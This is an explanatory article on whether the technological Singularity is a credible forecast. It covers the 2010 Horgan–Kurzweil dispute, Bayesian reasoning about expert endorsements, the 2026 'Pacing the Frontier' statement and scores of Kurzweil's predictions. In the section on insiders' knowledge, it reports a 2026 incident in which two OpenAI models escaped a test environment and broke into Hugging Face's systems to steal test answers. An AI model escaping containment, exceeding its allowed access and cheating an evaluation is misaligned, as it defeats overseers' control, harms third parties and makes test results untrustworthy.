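# Is the Singularity a Credible Forecast or a Cult-like Belief? Expert Authority and the Record of Neuroscience and Genetics

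## What is the Singularity, and what was the 2010 dispute about?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted point after which machine intelligence, or human intelligence enhanced by machines, changes the world faster than unaided humans can follow. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, dates it to 2045. Many believers also expect people to live much longer and minds to run partly or wholly on computers. In June 2010 the science journalist John Horgan called the belief a cult. The short exchange over that charge depended on claims about genetics, brain research and computing, which can now be assessed against sixteen more years of results.

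### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity has no finite value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stan Ulam later recalled a conversation about technology speeding up until human affairs "as we know them" could not continue.

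Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

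The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge had been writing about a technological singularity since 1983. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which it might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that, together with their users, amount to a superhuman intelligence
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
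- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge added in the paper that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to it, and thought that without such intelligence the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb.

Kurzweil (2005) greatly broadened the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases this on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially and that each advance speeds the next. He estimated that the rate of technical innovation was doubling every decade and the power of information technology roughly every year. Kurzweil acknowledges that growth would stay finite throughout,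 so this is not strictly a singularity, but it would look like a break in history to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

The term has since become common in business journalism. Fortune ran a package of articles titled "Welcome to the Singularity" in November 2026, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has declared that AI has already reached the Singularity, according to Green in *The Singularity, Apparently*.

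### Several forecasts under one name

Kurzweil's version contains at least four forecasts, and plenty of people accept some of them and reject the rest.

Good's argument requires only that machines will surpass human intelligence, and Vinge's paper is mostly about that claim. The Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that Kurzweil expects machines to reach the human level around 2029 and the Singularity to occur in 2045. The two are therefore separate events even in his own forecast.

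Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with their machines. He imagines microscopic robots that enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers, increasing intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He now advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he describes AI as another way humans expand who they are. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider raises an objection that would apply even if all the engineering worked: after enough changes, the person who remains may no longer be you.

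Kurzweil predicts that minds will move onto computers. Full "uploading" would require whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he also expects something much more modest by the end of this decade, digital copies of individual people assembled from their messages, photographs and videos. He calls such a copy "You 2". Making one would not require a brain scan, and it might only be a good imitation.

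Kurzweil predicts that ageing and disease will stop limiting how long people live. In 2005 he wrote that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living forever. He now expects "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when medicine would add at least as much life expectancy each year as a person loses by growing a year older, though accidents would still kill people.

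These forecasts rely on different sciences, so evidence against one need not count against another. A long run of failed Alzheimer's drugs weakens the forecast that disease will end, but it has almost no bearing on whether a computer program can design a better one. Scientists were distinguishing between the forecasts by 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the Singularity. According to the issue's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were all confident that machines would one day be conscious. They were much less hopeful about uploading, especially in time for anyone then alive. The introduction dismissed the promise of indefinite life but predicted that computers would become "ridiculously powerful".

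The forecasts are linked, though. In 2005, Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how it operates well enough to build a machine on the same principles. He predicted that scanners would improve every year, researchers would work out how each brain region operates, and engineers would have software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. If there were no other route, slow brain research would delay intelligent machines too. Intelligent machines could also help biology, because machines far cleverer than any biologist might solve problems that biologists could not. Success with machines would therefore make the medical forecasts more likely, but not certain. Kurzweil's full forecast needs every part to come true, so it can't be more probable than its least probable part.

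### The exchange of 2010

Horgan and Kurzweil had argued in public before. Horgan was a former senior writer at Scientific American who taught at the Stevens Institute of Technology. He had written *The End of Science*, on the limits of knowledge, and *The Undiscovered Mind*, on the difficulty of explaining the brain. *John Horgan On The End Of Science* (Danaylov, 2010) introduced him to a podcast audience as perhaps the best-known critic of Kurzweil and the Singularity. Horgan's degrees are in English and journalism, and he says openly on his website Mind-Body Problems that he has no scientific training. Kurzweil had been programming computers since the 1960s and had worked as an inventor and entrepreneur. By 2010 he was also selling health supplements with the physician Terry Grossman, his co-author on books about living longer.

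The two men debated on 25 October 2008 at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, an annual conference for people interested in the idea. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, was in the audience and wrote down Horgan's examples of fields where progress had been flat:

- nuclear fusion
- ending infectious disease
- the "war on cancer" that President Nixon had declared
- gene therapy
- the treatment of mental illness

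Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially, but he answered that a field begins to do so once it becomes an information science, and that medicine was now becoming one. Wood records no disagreement over the list itself and thought Kurzweil had good evidence. The two speakers disagreed, more precisely than most of those who argued in 2010, about whether medicine's past pace was still a guide to its future once biologists worked mainly with digital data.

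Ashlee Vance's article "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday" prompted the second round. It took up two pages of the New York Times's Sunday business section in mid-June 2010. Vance wrote about Kurzweil and about Singularity University, a school in California that the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page had helped Kurzweil set up. Its ten-week graduate course cost $25,000. One of the people behind it, Peter Diamandis, told participants he was aiming to live 700 years, and when they laughed, he insisted he meant it.

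Readers disagreed about the tone. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* called the piece fairly respectful. A blogger at The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of such projects, found it credulous. From the school's side, Ismael (2010), in *The New York Times explained*, accepted the facts but complained that the narrow focus hid the school's main purpose of applying fast-moving technologies to global problems.

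Horgan's response, *Singularity Schtick*, appeared on Scientific American's blog network. He called the article an "enormous puff piece" and acknowledged that "cult" was his own word, not the newspaper's. He took Vance to be implying that the Singularity deserves to be taken seriously because smart, accomplished people believe in it. Horgan answered that he also knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. Vance did include a sceptic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who held that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Horgan thought Huebner sounded as kooky as Kurzweil.

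Kurzweil had also inferred from the small size of the human genome that the brain must be far simpler than it looks. Horgan replied that for a decade or two neuroscientists and geneticists had mainly been discovering deeper levels of complexity, which had thwarted medical applications. He cited recent newspaper reporting. Nicholas Wade and Andrew Pollack had written in the Times that decoding the genome had so far done little for medicine, and Pollack had also covered a string of failures among targeted cancer drugs. The Wall Street Journal had described a similar run of failures in Alzheimer's research. Horgan ended the post by wondering whether Kurzweil still believed his own message or was just selling books and supplements.

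All of this evidence is about biology and medicine, and none is about computers or AI, so Horgan's case counts against the forecast of superhuman machines only if building them depends on understanding the brain. His *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), written for the IEEE Spectrum issue, made that connection more openly. In it, neuroscientists complained that Singularity enthusiasts underrated the brain, and the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman stressed that every brain is unique and keeps changing with experience. Horgan also made the religious comparison before the 2010 post, ending the 2008 essay by calling the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", in a passage that Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish reprinted under the title *The Singularity* (2008).

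Aaron Saenz replied on 1 July 2010 at Singularity Hub, a website that followed these technologies. He conceded that practical results were still few, but argued that early progress always looks small and that research in genetics and neuroscience had not stopped.

### The arguments step by step

Three arguments come out of this exchange, and each depends on a premise that its users tend to leave unspoken.

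The argument from credentials is the one Horgan found in the Times article and rejected:

1. Many accomplished people believe that the Singularity is coming.
2. If accomplished people believe a forecast, that is good reason to believe it.
3. So there is good reason to believe that the Singularity is coming.

Horgan accepted the opening premise and even listed some of the admirers, including Bill Gates. The Catholics and Buddhists he cites are counterexamples to step 2, because they show that accomplishment in general guarantees nothing. They leave open whether accomplishment in a relevant field counts for something.

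Horgan's own case is the argument from complexity:

1. Kurzweil's forecast requires researchers to understand the brain and master disease within a few decades.
2. For the past decade or two, the more they have studied brains and genes, the more complexity they have found, and this has blocked medical applications.
3. The same pattern will hold over the coming decades.
4. So the forecast is not credible.

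The argument relies heavily on step 3, which Horgan never defends. That step extends a trend, which is what he distrusts Kurzweil for doing. Step 1 fits the medical forecasts and uploading well, but machine intelligence less well.

Saenz's too-early reply is aimed at the use Horgan makes of missing cures:

1. Research takes a long time to reach practical use, and exponential growth looks small at first.
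2. So practical results would have been scarce in 2010 even if the forecast were true.
3. An observation that we should expect whether or not a forecast is true is no evidence against it.
4. So the scarcity of results in 2010 is no evidence against the forecast.

Kurzweil had illustrated the point about growth with a story of lily pads that double in number every few days. When they cover less than 1 percent of a lake, its owner thinks it safe to go on holiday, and seven doublings later the pads cover the whole lake. The arithmetic is right, since seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. But Kurzweil stipulated that the pads keep doubling, and Horgan denied that medical progress does. The reply also gives no reason to expect a Singularity. At best it answers one objection, and only for a while, because as the predicted dates approach, slow progress can no longer be explained as an early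 stage of exponential growth.

### Horgan in 2025

Horgan (2025) returned to the subject on 25 October 2025 in *The Singularity Cult*. He writes that he used to find the cult funny but that it now scares him. In San Jose in 2008, he had played the "token skeptic" for laughs, telling a story about a drug trip in which he became a god-like cosmic computer and did not enjoy it.

He gives two reasons for the change, ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT surprised him, and although he expects the AI bubble to burst, he thinks the technology is here to stay. Several of the world's richest men, including Altman, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, have come to believe in some version of the Singularity, and they have grown close to Trump, who has boosted investment in AI and cut its regulation. Horgan blames AI for environmental damage, inequality, weaker democracy and a greater risk of world war. These fears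 don't depend on the Singularity arriving, because even a false belief can do a lot of harm when the people who hold it have that much money and influence.

He has not changed his mind about the forecast itself, and he quotes and stands by his 2008 description of the Singularity as an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy. He sees no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since the debate, and no solution to the problem of how brains make minds. He calls ChatGPT impressive, but also a product of "automated-plagiarism algorithms" and vast databases. The list of stagnant fields he read out in San Jose did not include the field that produced ChatGPT.

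## Is it evidence that accomplished people believe in the Singularity?

In a 2010 post for Scientific American, Horgan compares accomplished believers in the Singularity with accomplished Catholics and Buddhists. The comparison works even for readers who don't share his view of religion. Christians traditionally expect to live once and then rise from the dead, while Buddhists expect to live again and again. Both religions have brilliant followers, and they can't all be right, so some brilliant people are mistaken. Accomplished people's belief in the Singularity therefore can't prove that it is coming.

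Horgan drew a slightly stronger conclusion, that the faith of such people doesn't make their doctrines "any more credible". Taken literally, this would be true only if able people were no more likely to believe a claim when it is true than when it is false. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast is unreliable, but hearing it is still some reason to look for a fire. How strong a reason depends on how often the alarm goes off when there is a fire and how often it goes off when there isn't.

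Whether accomplished people's belief counts as evidence also depends on their field. In a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan described himself as "perpetually astonished" by smart people who believe things he finds preposterous. His example was Francis Collins, the geneticist who then directed the US National Institutes of Health and who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Collins's career gives him no special knowledge of resurrection, but a layperson would have good reason to listen to him about what the genome can do for medicine, which is part of what Kurzweil's forecast depends on.

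### What one endorsement is worth

Bayes's rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence, makes this more exact. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose accomplished people would endorse the Singularity forecast 30 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. These numbers are invented, but they are close together because a forecast this hopeful would probably attract plenty of admirers either way. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the forecast is true by 30/20, or 1.5. Someone who first gave the forecast a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 1.5 to 4, or about 27 percent.

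This is weak evidence, but weak evidence adds up when the people giving it judge independently. Ten independent endorsements would each multiply the odds by 1.5, for a combined factor of about 58, raising the probability from 20 percent to about 94 percent. That multiplication is almost never valid for real lists of famous believers, because the people on them influence one another and somebody chose whom to list.

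The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out what happens when believers influence one another. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim. Their joint belief multiplies the odds by

[P(X believes | true) / P(X believes | false)] × [P(Y believes | X believes, true) / P(Y believes | X believes, false)]

The left-hand bracket is the 1.5 from the example. The right-hand bracket is what Y's opinion adds for someone who already knows what X thinks. If X is a guru and Y a blind follower, Y will agree with X whether or not the claim is true, so the right-hand bracket is 1/1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. Goldman shows that a less slavish follower, who agrees with X only 80 percent of the time, also adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true.

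Most real followers probably fall in between. Suppose that nine people hear of the forecast from one enthusiast, and that each would endorse it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 75 percent if it were false. If all nine endorse it, the ten endorsements together multiply the odds that it is true by about 2.7. This raises the probability from 20 percent to 40 percent, well below 94 percent.

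Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts isn't always true and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. People should hesitate to ignore followers altogether, because someone who chooses carefully whom to follow provides some evidence that the leader is reliable, even if he never checks what the leader says. So it matters whether the followers are good at choosing, which a reader of newspaper profiles will rarely know.

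Choosing which people to name can distort the estimate just as much. On the numbers above, each accomplished person who considers the forecast and declines to endorse it multiplies the odds by 70/80, or 0.875. If a reporter asks ten independent people and three endorse it, the starting probability of 20 percent rises only to about 25 percent. If two endorse it, the probability falls to about 16 percent. Somebody who hears only about the endorsers can't make this calculation. With many thousands of accomplished people to choose from, a writer could fill a page with believers whether the forecast was true or false.

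### Which experts deserve trust

Douglas Walton, a Canadian specialist in the study of argument, treated the appeal to experts as a reasonable but provisional kind of inference. If an expert in a subject asserts something within that subject, a listener may tentatively accept it. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives six questions that a listener should be ready to ask:

- How credible is this person as an expert?
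- Is the person an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
- What exactly did the person assert, and does it imply the claim?
- Is the person personally reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the person's assertion rest on evidence?

Asking any of these questions suspends the inference until someone gives an adequate answer. Walton also lists narrower questions, including whether the expert is biased, and warns of a halo effect that makes people reluctant to question an authority. An earlier version of his list included the question of whether the supposed expert was merely popular or a celebrity.

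Some philosophers are more pessimistic. Walton reports that Moti Mizrahi considers arguments from expert opinion weak even when the expert is genuine, because studies have found experts to be only slightly more accurate than chance. The obvious way to check a forecaster is to look at their record so far, which Goldman thought might be a layperson's best evidence. Kurzweil and his critics have made predictions with dates, so their records can be checked.

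Goldman illustrates how interests affect expert judgement with a 1999 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, which compared published research on new cancer drugs by source of funding. Studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for studies sponsored by drug companies. The company-funded researchers may have been sincere, but Goldman argues that interests can make sincere opinions less accurate too. He adds that a whole field can share a bias, in which case agreement within it is weaker evidence than it seems.

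The question about fields is especially awkward for the Singularity. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls people "epistemic trespassers" when they are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. The chemist Linus Pauling had two Nobel Prizes when he announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and vitamin manufacturers helped pay for his campaign. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effect. According to Ballantyne, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it, and Pauling's expertise in chemistry gave him neither for cancer medicine.

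Ballantyne focuses mainly on what he calls hybridized questions, which people can answer reliably only by combining evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes geology, palaeontology and climate science. Evaluating Kurzweil's full forecast takes computing, neuroscience, genetics and medicine, and arguably economics as well. Hardly anyone is an expert in all of these, so almost everyone who confidently accepts or rejects the whole forecast is trespassing, including Kurzweil and Horgan.

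Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field or confine themselves to a narrower question. He considers three excuses for doing neither: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that one's own evidence already settles the matter, and that one's skills carry over. He thinks these excuses seldom apply. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, reply that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, but must also know when to defer and to whom. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to draw the boundaries between fields. That is difficult to settle here because the question of when machines will surpass people belongs to no established discipline. A computer scientist, an economist and a historian of technology could each plausibly claim it as part of their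 field.

Narrower claims still help. A machine-learning researcher can say with some authority that software will soon do most AI research. The same researcher can also say that if more intelligence can solve ageing, progress against it may speed up, while leaving biologists to judge whether it can.

An expert's standing should also count for less once the arguments are public. A layperson listens to an expert because the expert has probably seen good evidence that the layperson hasn't. Someone who has read and understood the whole case no longer needs the expert's belief as a sign that a case exists. This holds only for people who can follow the reasoning, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) warns that they are rare. It describes a layperson's attempt to settle disputes between experts unaided as extremely unpromising, because training gives experts such an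 advantage. An expert may also know of counterevidence that the published argument omits. But Kurzweil set out his graphs and dates at book length, and a reader who has worked through them learns very little more from knowing who admired the book.

### The admirers of 2010

Horgan named seven admirers and helpers of Kurzweil, apart from the people who sold longevity products with him. Bill Gates had praised Kurzweil's books. Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, and the investor Peter Thiel admired him. Sergey Brin and Larry Page had helped set up Singularity University. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins appeared in Kurzweil's film.

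Gates, Brin and Page knew a great deal about software, so their opinions about computers deserved some weight. Diamandis had a medical degree but had made his name in space ventures. Dershowitz's legal career gave him no expertise on any part of the forecast. None of the seven was a working neuroscientist or geneticist, and Horgan took his objections from those two fields.

It is also unclear what most of them asserted. A person can praise a book, appear in a film or fund a school that teaches promising technologies without committing to the book's predicted dates. Executives who enrolled at the school may have wanted useful contacts. Asking Walton's question about what exactly each expert said would have left considerably fewer believers than the Times article suggested.

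These judgements were not independent either. Nearly all of the names became publicly known as believers through Kurzweil's own books, film and school, which resembles Goldman's example of the guru. Diamandis co-founded the school, so he had a stake in the idea's popularity, as did Kurzweil. All this supports Horgan's practical conclusion about the 2010 list, although the general rule he gave for it was too broad.

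The list of believers had come to include more scientists by the time the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) set out to rebut them in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He counted the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark among "some of the smartest people alive" who thought that superhuman AI might take over. He also mentioned a panel of nine AI experts who all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. The panel was part of a conference on that subject, which people who thought the idea absurd would usually not attend.

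### Hinton and the laboratory heads

The believers of 2026 are harder to dismiss. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that helped create modern AI, and he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the figure was "not unreasonable".

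Hinton is plainly an expert on how artificial neural networks learn, and the salary he gave up was a reason to keep quiet. But he fears something different from what Kurzweil promises. Both expect machines to surpass people, and a 10 percent risk of extinction implies a substantial chance of very powerful machines fairly soon. That risk isn't evidence that people will merge with machines or live for centuries. Hinton's expertise is less relevant to whether today's AI is conscious, as he suspects it is. Very few cognitive scientists share that view, according to a 2026 essay in Prospect by the science writer Philip Ball.

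The heads of AI companies know their own systems but have large fortunes at stake. A chief executive who says that his product will soon outthink everybody is also telling investors that it will be valuable. Warnings may frighten customers and invite regulation, but they also advertise how powerful the product is. Statements against the speaker's own interests are usually better evidence, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has made some. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that he said a security breach in July 2026 had forced the company to pause its own model training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

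### The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest recent display of belief among people who build AI is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement had 1,224 signatures the next day, when the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

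The signatories write that the leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities then growing too fast for anyone to understand or control. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which is close to the Singularity as most people define it. But they present it as a risk, give no date, and add that it's hard to predict how much automation will speed things up. They make no claim about brains, uploading or ageing.

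People also signed for different reasons, so the total of 1,224 measures only their agreement with a modest request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, mainly wants shared awareness that companies need to coordinate, and would prefer that they design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, a much bolder claim than any in the statement.

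The senior signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders, have relevant expertise. The others are more varied. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as research scientists. Of its 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic and 267 signed anonymously. The anonymous signatories can't have signed to impress the public, but outsiders can't check what they know.

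Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and calculated that 9.8 percent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The rest aren't necessarily sceptics, because the statement had been public for less than a day, many employees may not have seen it, and some may accept the forecast but dislike the request. The figures also don't establish that most staff agree. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, so his employees could sign without opposing him.

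AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, which gives the signatories a financial reason to believe in the technology's importance, but also a reason to oppose a slowdown that could make those shares worth less. But Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want rules that would bind every competitor, because none can slow down alone without falling behind. Asking for a slowdown that rivals must share requires less sacrifice than actually slowing down, so the request is weaker evidence of conviction than Altman's pause in training.

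Signatories are self-selected even before they sign, because people who expect machine intelligence to transform the world are more likely to work on it. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind explained his signature by saying that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. His belief came first, so his presence in the field is not evidence that working there convinced him. Similarly, almost everyone who has mastered astrology believes in it, largely because believers are more likely to study it. AI researchers have an advantage over astrologers, since outsiders can see whether their programs work, but seeing a program work does not test a forecast of what its successors will do.

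Broader statements have a smaller share of experts among their signatories. A 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence attracted more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and politicians. They want no superintelligence developed without strong public support, so it makes sense for them to show that the public is worried. But the religious leaders' and politicians' signatures add almost no evidence about whether superintelligence is coming.

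### What surveys of researchers can add

Surveys reduce self-selection because the organizers choose whom to ask. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to forecast progress, and 2,778 responded. Together, they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a 2022 survey. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when all human *occupations* would be fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

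Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so a considered opinion about adoption doesn't easily explain a gap of 69 years. It seems more likely that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. They were experts in building systems and may have rarely worked on predicting dates.

A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, had 475 respondents, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Someone who gave that answer could still expect a different approach to succeed soon. Both surveys came before the events that alarmed the signatories of 2026, so they are poor guides to what the same researchers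 would say now.

### Do the people who build AI know best?

In his Prospect essay, Ball objects to the weight that journalists and politicians give to insiders. He wrote it after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball was dismayed by how few reporters asked where such claims came from. He writes that they assumed the people making the technology must know best.

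He thinks the industry has encouraged this assumption by promoting a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. Enthusiasts and doomsayers both benefit from the myth, since both proclaim how powerful the technology is. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that the news media believe industry figures too readily and put critics in a "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise in the debate, which is reasonable because the forecast depends on many fields.

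But builders do see evidence that others can't. In the breach that led to Altman's pause, Nolan reports, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion by itself, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing only later. One of the models was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no outside linguist or philosopher could have examined it. If OpenAI's researchers had said in early July that their unreleased systems were becoming hard to contain, their word would have been better evidence than an outsider's doubts.

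This advantage covers what the systems can do now and perhaps what the next few will do, but it weakens with each further step. The builders have not watched an AI improve itself to far beyond human ability, and they have no private evidence about how hard it is to cure Alzheimer's disease. Secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking what they say, so outsiders have to rely on trust where the financial interests are largest. Publishing the evidence reduces the need for that trust. Once OpenAI had described the breach, a security engineer with no opinion of Altman could judge how serious it was.

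As part of his case, Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and warns that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's concentrations of power alone. Stilgoe is an expert on how governments regulate technology and may well be right about what lawmakers neglect. But he could be right about that even if superhuman machines were certain to arrive in 2030, so his argument about priorities is weak evidence that they won't.

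### The same tests for sceptics

Sceptics also make claims outside their fields, as the physicist Jonathan Huebner did when he judged the history of innovation. Anil Seth, whom Ball quotes on why people mistake fluent language for consciousness, is a leading consciousness researcher. His expertise is directly relevant to Hinton's suspicion that AI is already aware, but much less relevant to whether AI will outperform scientists, because a machine might do that without being aware.

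Bender's knowledge of linguistics is relevant to how language models handle words, but it doesn't by itself make her an authority on how capable those models will become. Ball claims that AI's real successes in recent years have come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is fair to ask him Walton's question about evidence. OpenAI's general-purpose models, which weren't built only for hacking, found an unknown software flaw and used it to break into another company.

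Critics have interests too. If Kurzweil were right, Horgan would have to take back much of *The End of Science*. Others earn fees and attention as dissenters, or have years of public statements to defend. The sums are tiny compared with the value of an AI company, so money probably distorts critics' judgement less, but concern for reputation can also distort it. Editors and conference organisers who want balance often turn to the same few sceptics, which can make their doubts seem widely shared.

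Evidence of bad motives, on either side, is a reason to discount a person's opinion but not a reason to think it false. When Horgan told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who never went to college, that the Singularity was an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people". Yudkowsky argued that some people will be escapist whatever computer science allows, so their escapism is not strong evidence about it. In terms of odds, showing that a believer is biased lowers the value of his endorsement from 1.5 toward 1, but it would have to fall below 1 to count against the forecast. Kurzweil's supplement business is therefore a reason to judge his forecast by his data rather than his enthusiasm.

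Yudkowsky also declined to be counted among Kurzweil's followers. In the interview with Horgan, he said that merging with machines was an unlikely route to superhuman intelligence and that nobody could predict when AI would arrive by extending a graph of computer power. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. He asked instead whether an AI that improves itself by some amount can then find further improvements k times as large. If k stays above 1 for long enough, the gains grow into an intelligence explosion. If k stays at one half, all the later improvements together add only as much as the original one, and the process fizzles out. Yudkowsky offered no measurement of k, but argued that it was high, citing evidence such as the evolution of human intelligence and the progress of chess programs beyond human level.

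## How have the dated predictions of believers and sceptics fared?

Kurzweil won his honours for inventions such as a reading machine for the blind and speech-recognition software. These show that he is a very good engineer, but not that he can predict what the world will look like in twenty years. But he has published dated predictions since 1990, and anyone can check the ones that have come due. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that this track record was even better evidence than credentials.

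A record of past predictions is especially useful where experts have little chance to learn from their mistakes. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises research which found that experts do well at tasks that they repeat often, can break into parts and get quick feedback on. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI does so once or twice and may die before the outcome is known. Shorter-range predictions come closest to giving such feedback, as long as someone other than the forecaster scores them.

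### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and found nine volunteers through Reddit and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, to rate them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* reports 531 ratings in total, with one volunteer rating all 172 statements and another only ten. Each volunteer worked through the list in a different random order, so nobody could pick out just the best or worst predictions. A separate group, from a volunteering website called Youtopia, rated the same statements much more harshly.

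Kurzweil also graded the same book's predictions for 2009 himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the essentially correct ones as hits gives him 127 out of 147, or 86 percent.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the 2019 predictions. He used 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom marked them all. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

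| Who marked the predictions | Statements | Right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

In the volunteers' rows, "right" includes weakly true and "wrong" includes weakly false. Rounding takes the last row to 101 percent.

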